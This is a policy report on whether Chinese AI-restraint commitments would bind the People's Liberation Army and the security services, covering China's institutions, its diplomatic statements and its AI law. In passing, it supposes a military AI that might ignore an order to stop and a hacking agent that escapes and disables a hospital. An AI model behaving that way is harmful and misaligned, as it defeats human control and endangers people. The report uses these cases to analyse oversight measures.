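# Whether Chinese commitments to restrain AI would bind the People's Liberation Army and the security services

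## Who runs AI in China, and what does "bind" mean?

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through civilian agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, works with several ministries to write the rules for recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, and companies file paperwork on their algorithms with it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has a separate chain of command. A Chinese leader's promise to limit some kind of AI, slow it down or tell other governments about it therefore may or may not apply to the PLA, the state arms makers, or the police and intelligence ministries.

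Such a promise is a restraint commitment: a state undertakes to limit, delay, disclose or forbid some development or use of AI, whether by treaty, joint statement or domestic law. The subject moved up the diplomatic agenda in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

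### One Party, two hierarchies

The Chinese Communist Party stands above every state body, and Article 1 of the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) codifies its leadership. Two hierarchies run below the Party and meet only near the top.

The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and the ministries work under it. Article 89 of the Constitution puts it in charge of the economy, science, public security and foreign affairs, including the power to conclude treaties. It also directs "the development of national defense". Under Article 14 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), that covers defense spending, weapons research and production, economic mobilization, conscription and veterans, but the list does not include command of troops.

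The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands China's armed forces. Under Article 15 of the defense law, it directs all the armed forces, issues military regulations, appoints and disciplines personnel, and decides what weapons and equipment the forces get. There is formally a Party CMC and a state CMC, but they have the same members, so in practice they are one commission. Article 21 puts the armed forces under Party leadership. *China's Updated National Defense Law*, an analysis of the 2020 revision published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, says more bluntly that the PLA answers to the Party, not the state.

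The CMC works under a "chairman responsibility system", which gives the final say to its chairman, Xi Jinping, who is also the Party's general secretary and the state president. By October 2026, purges had left only one general, Zhang Shengmin, on the commission with him, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

The two hierarchies are connected in a few ways. On paper, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, oversees the work of both the State Council and the CMC. It also decides whether to ratify treaties. Article 17 of the defense law requires the State Council and the CMC to set up a mechanism for coordinating on major defense issues. They also share control of weapons research. These connections matter for any commitment on AI because the State Council's side concludes the treaty, and the CMC's side would have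 to carry it out inside a military laboratory.

### The agencies

The CAC has led on AI rules so far. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how the CAC drafts a regulation, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, so it answers to the Party leadership more directly than an ordinary ministry does. Its main tool is the algorithm registry. Developers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must report to the registry how they train them and on which data, and complete a security self-assessment.

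Two State Council ministries handle the technology itself. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media, and Sheehan expected its role to grow as regulation moved from online content to industrial uses. The Ministry of Science and Technology deals with research. An expert committee connected to it wrote China's early statements on AI ethics, but the ministry did not sign the more targeted rules.

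The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police ministry, also under the State Council. It both regulates and uses AI, since it co-signed the same two sets of rules and the police are large users of AI for surveillance. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Stokes (2024) judged that image recognition and training data from domestic repression probably help the PLA's own systems. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, is also formally a State Council ministry. A Party commission for political and legal affairs supervises both ministries. The MSS is not among the signatories of the AI documents that Sheehan listed. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary body that deals with riots and terrorism,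 answers to the CMC despite its name.

That leaves the defense conglomerates, the large state-owned groups that design and build China's weapons and military electronics, such as the radar maker China Electronics Technology Group. As enterprises, they fall under the State Council, which leads defense research and production, but the CMC decides what equipment the armed forces will have and plans its development. A conglomerate's AI team could plausibly take direction from either.

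### Military-civil fusion and frontier AI

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and infrastructure between the civilian economy and the military. Officials now often call it the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Its legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the National People's Congress defense law, which make "civil-military integration" and "priority to military products" principles of the defense industry and direct the state to draw on the whole of society's resources.

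The evidence on how much sharing goes on is thinner. Stokes called the program's scope ambiguous in practice and described its aim as taking over selected private advances, including some that Chinese researchers developed with foreign partners. A Party meeting in July 2024 resolved to advance fusion by reforming the defense science and industry sectors, but the resolution gave no details or timeline, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The evidence doesn't justify assuming that the army automatically gets every good civilian model, or that a civilian company has no connection to the army.

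Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which take very large amounts of computing power ("compute") to train. Much of the AI that armies want is simpler. Stokes cited researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who reviewed 343 PLA equipment contracts and found AI purchases in seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare, command and control, and automatic target recognition. Software that picks out ships in radar images can be small, but a general model that reads intelligence reports and drafts operational plans might have to be a frontier model or be built from one. The contract study dates from 2021, before the boom in large language models, so the mix of purchases has probably shifted.

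### What a commitment would require of a PLA laboratory

People use "restraining AI" for at least four quite different things, and a military laboratory would feel each of them differently.

A cap or pause on large training runs restricts the making of a model, whatever its purpose. Governments would express a cap as a number of operations (FLOP). If the limit were 10²⁶, a laboratory with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 116 days. To comply, the laboratory would have to stop there, train something smaller, or never start. A pause would be simpler and harsher, since the laboratory would have to halt a run already under way.

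Limits on use restrict what a finished AI system may do but not how it is trained. Of the possible limits on military AI, these are the ones the two governments have discussed most concretely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying only that AI should remain "under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. For a PLA laboratory building software that matches missiles to targets, the American version would mean adding a step where an officer approves or refuses the strike. A rule on nuclear command would mean never using the software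 in launch decisions. That second rule might require little change, since Stokes already expected Chinese leaders to keep AI away from such decisions for some years because they control nuclear weapons so tightly.

Incident reporting forces disclosure but doesn't restrict the model or its use. If a PLA laboratory were testing a hacking agent that got loose and shut down a hospital abroad, the laboratory would have to report this quickly up its chain to whoever runs the channel to Washington, and in doing so admit that the agent exists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. A PLA laboratory is not a company, so the rules would have to include it explicitly.

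Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. A military model may never go on sale or online, so to cover it, a commitment to test before release would have to count handing the model to a unit as release. The laboratory would then have to check before the handover whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or ignore an order to stop. Whether the laboratory would have to show anyone the results depends on the text of the commitment. Exchanging best practices, which is all that Bessent described, would not require it to.

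### Four questions inside "bind"

Whether a commitment would "bind" the PLA or the security services is several questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

1. Does the text cover the program? This is a matter of reading. The armed forces must obey the law under Article 5 of the Constitution and Article 23 of the defense law, but that only helps if the particular law describes what they are doing. The CAC's registry, for instance, takes in algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. A program that spots submarines does neither.
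2. Does someone with authority over the program order compliance? An order can reach a laboratory that no published text covers, and a text can cover a laboratory that never receives an order. For the PLA the order would have to come down through the CMC. For the MSS and MPS it would come from the State Council or from the Party directly.
3. Does the program depend on people, models or chips that the commitment restricts? If a military team builds on a civilian company's model, then a limit on the company slows the team, even if nobody had the team in mind. Military-civil fusion makes this question harder to answer from outside, because sharing is the point of the policy and its extent is unclear.
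4. Could outsiders detect a breach? Stokes pointed out that AI for command, intelligence and logistics is mostly software, and so harder to see with tools like satellite imagery than weapons are. A program can obey a commitment without anyone abroad being able to confirm it. The reverse can happen as well.

A hypothetical case shows how different meanings of "bind" can lead to different answers. Suppose Beijing and Washington sign a joint statement that neither country will start a training run above 10²⁶ operations without telling the other. China implements it through a CAC regulation on companies that offer AI services to the public. The regulation also requires cloud firms to report any customer's job above the threshold and wait for clearance. A PLA institute then plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that will sift intercepted communications. The institute's own computers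 are too small, so it rents 20,000 chips from a commercial cloud firm. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the job would take about 174 days.

The joint statement refers to countries, so on a plain reading it covers the institute, but the regulation does not, because the institute offers nothing to the public. Nobody has ordered the institute to comply either, since the CMC has sent no instruction and the CAC has no power to send one. But the institute depends on cloud computing, which the commitment restricts. The cloud firm has to report the job and hold it until the CAC clears it, so the run may stall anyway, unless the firm decides that a military customer is an exception, which is easy to imagine. American satellites might identify the data center and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they could not distinguish this run from one that trains a shopping assistant, and the cloud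 firm's report stays in Beijing.

If the institute gets a large enough computer of its own, the dependence disappears but the other three answers stay the same. If instead the CMC's chairman orders the institute to hold off, the run stops that afternoon, and Washington knows no more about it than before.

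## What has China promised about military AI?

Chinese officials have made statements about military AI at the United Nations, at international summits and in meetings with American presidents. Unlike the CAC's rules, these statements are about weapons and armed forces, so they clearly concern the PLA. But none of them is a treaty, and in most of them officials advise "all countries" without saying what China itself will do or stop doing.

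### The 2018 offer to ban autonomous weapons

In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva, China's delegation said it was willing to negotiate a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A protocol would bind China if China ratified it, so the offer was more ambitious in legal form than anything China has said about military AI since.

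It had two large gaps. The delegation proposed to ban only use, so an army could go on developing and stockpiling the weapons. A working paper that China filed the same month also gave fully autonomous weapons five characteristics:

1. They carry enough of a payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
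5. They learn by themselves, and their abilities can grow beyond what people expected.

Most people would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it circles over a battlefield, finds radar antennas with its own software and dives on them without human approval. But it lacks the third characteristic if its operator can recall it, and it lacks the fourth because it attacks only radars. The natural reading is that the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, which would exclude this drone. A weapon with all five would be nearly useless to any army, since it could attack its own side. The law of war already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians.

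Elsa Kania, a researcher on the PLA, described China's approach at the time as strategic ambiguity. In 2022 China filed another paper that made its position clearer but not much stricter. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the same five characteristics, and acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous as long as people keep control and can suspend them at any time, so the drone with a recall button would be acceptable.

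The Geneva talks work by consensus, while the UN General Assembly votes. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with China among the 11 countries that abstained. The Geneva group's mandate ran to a CCW review conference due in November 2026. In 2026 China still said publicly that the UN should lead and that any rules should rest on broad consensus. In practice, requiring consensus lets China, or any other large military power, hold up a text it dislikes.

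### Advice to all countries, 2021 to 2023

In December 2021, China widened the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI in general with a position paper for the CCW. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) describes the paper as "perspectives and recommendations" on matters including strategic security, military policy, law and ethics, and research and development. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the position paper's warning about "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts". A recommendation about research and development could in principle affect a PLA laboratory earlier than a rule on use would, but this one has no legal force and sets no threshold that a laboratory could cross.

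In February 2023 China joined the United States and around 60 other governments in endorsing a "call to action" in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The document called for using military AI responsibly and in line with international law, and invited governments to write national frameworks for it. It wasn't binding, so a government could endorse it without changing any of its programs, which is probably part of why so many did.

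Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to the research, development and use of military AI. The initiative is a political statement, and its call on military AI gives no criteria for judging whether a program is prudent.

### Seoul and Lima, 2024

REAIM's second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not. One passage called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

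Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two wordings are close, but they would place different limits on a PLA unit that runs early-warning radars. If the unit built software that merges radar and satellite data to alert commanders to incoming missiles, the Seoul passage would cover it because the software informs a decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so under it the unit could let the software issue alerts unchecked, provided that a person gave the order to fire.

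The Lima statement is a sentence in a summit readout. Nobody signed or ratified it, and it has no procedure for checking compliance. Even so, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the autumn summits of 2026, called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is also China's clearest statement ruling out a particular military use of AI.

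### The UN paper of 2025 and the A Coruña summit

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the paper that China had submitted to the UN under a General Assembly resolution on military AI. It is the fullest version of China's current position. Its legal status is that of a government's opinion. Two lines come closest to a restriction:

- Countries "should refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI". The sentence begins by accepting that they will enhance their "legitimate defense capabilities", so a large advantage seems to be acceptable and only an absolute one isn't.
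- "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control." This is stronger, since it has a "must" in it. But the paper doesn't define "relevant" or "control". Software that ranks targets for a missile brigade may not count as a weapon system at all, even though the missile does.

The paper also suggests a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. If it applied to military models, that would probably mean more work for a PLA laboratory than either of the two lines above. But the paper only proposes promoting such a system, and it leaves each country to write its own laws "based on their national conditions", so China would decide how far those laws extended into the armed forces.

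China took the same approach to the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the Foreign Ministry's account. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, led the delegation and repeated most of the 2025 principles. He also said China would advance "military intelligentization" (the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces), stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency". This is one of China's few statements about what it will do itself. The first undertaking is to build more military AI, and the other two set no measurable limit. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed its declaration, but China and the United States did not.

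### The 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November 2026. At the first meeting they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Beijing announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued a parallel statement when Asia Society published its analysis.

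In September the American and Chinese governments published separate accounts, which Lonergan quotes. In the American account, they agreed to establish the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI [super intelligence] incidents". In the Chinese account, they would continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse", and they affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A PLA laboratory could continue its work unchanged while its government took part in both the dialogue and the channel.

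The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November might have gone further, depending on whose account is right. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) contains the full Xinhua readout. Bessent gave the American version on CNBC the next day, and The Straits Times quoted his remarks at length. The table shows these wordings beside the earlier ones.

| Date | Who is speaking | Words | What they cover |
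|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in the American readout | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear launch decisions |
| September 2026 | The Chinese readout | "AI must be kept under human control" | All AI |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, describing both leaders | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Any military decision made by AI |
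| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, later in the same interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of major operations |

Bessent described an agreement between two presidents, but the Chinese readout attributes the line about human control only to Xi, who said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to that end. The drafters could have recorded an agreement on this, as they did elsewhere in the readout, where "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship. For Trump's part, the readout mentions super intelligence only as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

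Xi's sentence is also about AI in general, and the readout contains nothing about military use. Read literally, it is broader than Bessent's version, since "AI always remains under human control" has no exception for armies. But a slogan that broad is hard to turn into an order to a missile brigade, while Bessent's version is one a commander could follow.

The Chinese word for the human role is stricter. An officer who taps "approve" every four seconds on targets picked by a program is involved in the decision, but it would be a stretch to say that he controls it. Bessent's last formulation also covers only the launch of an operation, so it would be met if a general ordered an invasion and AI then chose every target for a month. The word "major" would need a definition, because an army could easily regard a single drone strike or cyberattack as minor.

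The English translations also differ slightly. Xinhua's version has Xi warning of "security risks" from AI, while Global Times (2026), a Party-owned newspaper, printed "safety risks". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so the English wording is not a sound basis for arguing about military scope.

No Chinese official appears to have repeated Bessent's version in English by late November. Soon after the meeting, *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, noted that Washington had yet to issue any readout. Trump told a press conference on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, a vaguer statement than Bessent's, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump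 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) still reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The two governments could have published a common text. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration during the same gathering, and Sinocism found the Chinese and American versions identical except for the translation of Xi's title. The declaration's four points reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they don't mention AI.

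That leaves two plausible explanations. Xi may have agreed orally to something like Bessent's rule and preferred not to publish it. Or Xi may have repeated his September line about human control, and Bessent may have described it as a military agreement because the Americans understood it that way. The second fits the documents better, since Xi's sentence barely changed between the two meetings. The first is still possible, since Bessent leads this track for the United States and had just returned from the trip, so he was well placed to know what the presidents told each other. Either way, the Chinese government has published nothing on major military operations that an official could cite to a PLA commander.

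### Who does the talking

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade and economic policy, was Bessent's counterpart in setting up the AI dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two met in New York shortly before the September summit. He Lifeng serves on the State Council, which doesn't command troops.

The other people named as possible participants were also civilians. Citing people briefed on the planning, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy in the Party's top leadership, might lead for China instead, and that the science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was the possible American participant. The list was still changing, so a military officer could have joined later, but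 the public accounts of the dialogue name none from either country.

The proposed agenda was also civilian. The Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves". They don't seem to have had PLA institutes in mind.

China had left its arms control officials out once before. At the first AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese team was led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society, and not by the officials who write China's UN statements on military AI. Asia Society lists the PLA, the MSS and the MPS among the bodies with a stake in AI policy, and argues that neither country has an institution that combines technical knowledge of advanced models with the authority to act on it. It sees much the same problem in Washington,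 where the Treasury hasn't traditionally had a major role in AI, and doubts that the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, should join the first rounds of talks.

Public statements also had not settled who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel might have to handle both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and that word of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. On the Chinese side, such a warning would probably have to start with the PLA, which runs those systems.

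The two armed forces do have their own channel, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. In a statement published by Global Times (2026), a Chinese defense ministry spokesperson said the two sides discussed how to deliver on the presidents' consensus and avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation". The spokesperson did not mention AI, though officers may have raised it, since the presidents' September consensus included the AI dialogue.

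Military commanders would have to carry out the undertakings that Bessent described, but the people known to have negotiated them have no authority over those commanders. A promise could have value anyway, because Xi took part in the meetings and chairs the CMC. Someone would still have to pass it on to the military chain of command, and there is no public evidence that anyone has.

### China's reasons, and how critics read them

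China's official explanation is that it wants the UN to write the rules, with all countries taking part. In its 2025 paper, China asks for "broad participation and extensive consensus". The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits outside the UN, so declining to sign there is at least consistent with that position, though the position doesn't explain why China signed in The Hague.

Geopolitechs summarizes a fuller account of Beijing's decision, written after A Coruña by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the capital's Party committee. Jin isn't a government spokesman, so his article is better evidence of how the state press sees the decision than of why officials made it. He wrote that "responsible use" was too vague, that the declaration could lock in Western technological dominance, and that China was catching up fast in military AI and needed room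 to develop and deploy it without unreasonable constraints. He added that rules on military AI are very hard to verify, so each side fears the other will cheat.

The point about catching up is frank, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about vagueness. If the declaration was too vague to bind anyone, signing it would not have constrained the PLA. China could also have proposed a more precise text if it wanted one, but its own proposals are at least as general as the declaration Jin criticized.

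Chen reported that shortly before the September talks, a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. The United States has made this demand easy to defend, since it didn't sign in A Coruña either, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

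*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, as saying that the year's summits had served Xi's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was judging the whole U.S.-China relationship, including trade and Taiwan, of which AI was a small part. On AI specifically, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argued that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now.

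Washington could cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons if the PLA's policy ever changed. The statement probably describes what the PLA would do anyway, so critics can fairly say that it restrains nothing. China has published no equivalent for conventional war.

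## Do civilian AI laws apply to the army and security services?

China has no general law on AI. It has ministry rules for particular services, two broad statutes on networks and data, and several academic proposals for a general AI law. The army falls outside nearly all of them, sometimes because the drafters excluded it and sometimes because the rules cover matters such as public websites rather than military activity. The police and intelligence ministries are in a different position.

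### Rules for services to the public

In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, China's rules for chatbots and image generators. The measures took effect on 15 August, a few months after the State Council announced that it would work toward an AI law, according to *Forum* (2023) from DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy.

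Article 2 applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Its final paragraph excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A military model used to analyse intercepted messages is therefore excluded without a special military exemption, just as a bank's in-house assistant is. The wording might cover a PLA recruiting office that put a chatbot on its public website, though it is hard to imagine the CAC enforcing the measures in that case.

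Enforcement has had the same focus. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office began investigating three companies for restoring services it had ordered offline. The violations it described included a website that cloned a user's voice without consent and another that made fake pictures of public figures. Geopolitechs (2025) called this the first publicly disclosed case of its kind. The measures also impose training-data duties on developers, but they don't limit the size of a training run, so China couldn't rely on them to keep a promise to cap training, even for civilian companies.

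### Military networks and military data

The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law are statutes, so they rank above ministry rules. Together they cover almost every network and data set in the country, including the government's own, but they leave the rules for military networks and data to the Central Military Commission (CMC).

Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law has the CMC regulate the protection of military networks separately. Lawmakers amended the law in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the new text, in force since January 2026. The amendments added an article on AI, Article 20, under which the state supports research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring. The article describes only what the state does, so it places no direct obligation on any developer, military or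 civilian.

The equivalent in the Data Security Law is Article 54. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), the CMC makes rules for military data "according to provisions separate from this Law". In the Chinese text printed underneath, it makes them separately but *yiju benfa*, "on the basis of this Law". On the Chinese wording, the army's rules should carry over the statute's main ideas, such as grading data by the harm a leak would do. The Chinese text of the Cybersecurity Law has no such phrase, so the CMC has more freedom to make its own rules for networks than for data.

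The legal difference is real but probably small in practice, because the Central Military Commission (CMC) both writes the military rules and supervises the people who follow them. Civilian regulators have no published way to check whether those rules match the statute.

Neither law defines "military network" or "military data". Suppose a commercial satellite company sells pictures of a foreign port to the PLA, which uses them to train software that recognizes warships. The pictures were ordinary commercial data when the company took them. To know whose rules apply, someone would have to decide whether they became military data when the PLA ordered them, when it received them, or only after an analyst labeled the ships.

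### The scholars' draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an unofficial draft of a full AI law. Five of its seven drafters were law professors at Chinese universities specializing in law, one was at an aeronautics university, and one worked for a government-affiliated telecommunications institute. The draft shows how legal experts who follow the subject closely expected to divide it up.

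Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research on AI, and free and open-source AI. It also requires the Central Military Commission to regulate "activities for the military development and utilization of AI" separately.

The exclusion depends on the activity, not on whether the army carries it out. A private company would be outside the law while building target-recognition software for the navy. The law might still apply to a PLA hospital that used a commercial program to read X-rays. The wording makes the CMC responsible for regulation but sets no deadline or minimum content, so the army could comply with a short internal notice.

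The army would be exempt from the parts of the draft that could be used to carry out a commitment to restrain AI. Developers of "critical AI", which includes foundation models above certain levels of compute, parameters and scale of use, would have to assess security risks every year and report to the regulator. All developers would have to report major security incidents, and developers of general-purpose AI would also have to submit the results of their safety assessments. If China promised Washington incident reports or tests before release, the government could keep that promise for companies by enforcing these articles, but the CMC would have to write equivalent rules for PLA laboratories.

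The research and open-source exclusions could matter as much as the military one. The draft doesn't define research, so an intelligence laboratory could plausibly describe a large training run as research until analysts start using the model. Chinese companies also tend to publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes. A police bureau could download a strong free model and argue that the law doesn't apply to it. That argument gets weaker once the bureau has retrained the model on its own files, since the new version is neither free nor open to anyone else.

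### The police and intelligence ministries

The MSS and the MPS are State Council ministries, and the draft has no exclusion for them. Article 84 would require any state organ that develops, provides or uses AI to comply with the law. Under other articles, state organs could use AI only as a reference when taking administrative actions, so a police officer couldn't fine someone based solely on an AI system's output. Anyone using AI on biometric data would need a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, which would at least give critics of a face-recognition network grounds to object.

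Ministries would face weaker sanctions than companies. A company that seriously broke the law could be fined up to 50 million yuan or five percent of its yearly turnover. If a ministry broke the law, its superior organ or a regulator would order it to correct itself, and the officials responsible would face administrative discipline. The regulators are State Council departments, each responsible for its own field, so the MPS could well end up regulating police AI. The MSS's superior organ is the State Council.

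The two statutes in force also give the ministries legal duties on data and network security that the PLA doesn't have, or has only through the CMC. Under the Data Security Law, state organs may collect and use data only within their legal duties, and officials who neglect data security face sanctions. Under Article 72 of the Cybersecurity Law, a state agency that protects its network badly is ordered by a higher agency to fix it.

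It would be a mistake to make too much of this. Two other bodies of law work against it.

Secrecy limits who can check whether a system follows the ordinary rules, but doesn't exempt it from them. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law requires networks that hold state secrets to meet the secrecy rules in addition to the ordinary ones. The Law on Guarding State Secrets covers work to protect national security and investigate crime, which is most of what the Ministry of State Security does and a good part of what the Ministry of Public Security does. An inspector from the Cyberspace Administration of China would need permission to see a system covered by that law, and any report would itself be secret. Neither the public nor a foreign government would find the system in a registry.

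The other is national-security law, which gives these ministries power over the companies that a commitment would regulate. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law requires organizations to hand over data once either ministry has obtained the required approvals. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets. If the MSS rather than a PLA institute rented the chips in the earlier cloud example and told the firm to keep the job secret, that duty would conflict with the firm's duty to report the job to the CAC. A lawyer could argue that either duty should prevail, but most managers would readily obey the MSS.

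The legal texts make it easier for the premier or the Party leadership to write an order to the two ministries, because the order would only tell them to follow laws that already name state organs.

### Where the official law stands

The State Council included a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans as a bill to prepare for the legislature. In the 2025 plan, it replaced the bill with a general line about advancing legislation for AI's "sound development". Geopolitechs reported that Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter of the scholars' version, argued in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that this was not a demotion. Zhang said that bills drop off these plans and come back, and that the government wanted to coordinate a central AI law with narrower ones on data and algorithms.

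The State Council's 2026 legislative plan, released on 11 May, mentions AI only in its preface, where the government undertakes to speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the plan lists 14 bills to send to the legislature and another 28 in preparation, and none of them is an AI law. The plan leaves room to add any project that the Party leadership assigns. It also shows that the army takes part when a bill plainly concerns it, since a CMC department is co-drafting the amendment to the defense mobilization law.

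Officials have sounded keener on an AI law since then. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's planning agency, said the government would speed up the law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The legislature's agenda for late August still had no AI bill, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国人大常委会下周二开会* (2026). On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law on AI.

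No official draft of the AI law seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so nobody outside the government knows whether it will have a military clause. It will probably include one similar to Article 95, because the cybersecurity and data statutes both have military clauses.

The legislature could include the army in an AI law. Statutes bind the armed forces too, and leaving the army out is a drafting habit that the Constitution doesn't require. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, departments of the State Council and the Central Military Commission share the work of controlling exports. An AI law could set one limit on training runs for everybody and have the civilian and military authorities each enforce it on their own side.

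### How a promise abroad becomes an order at home

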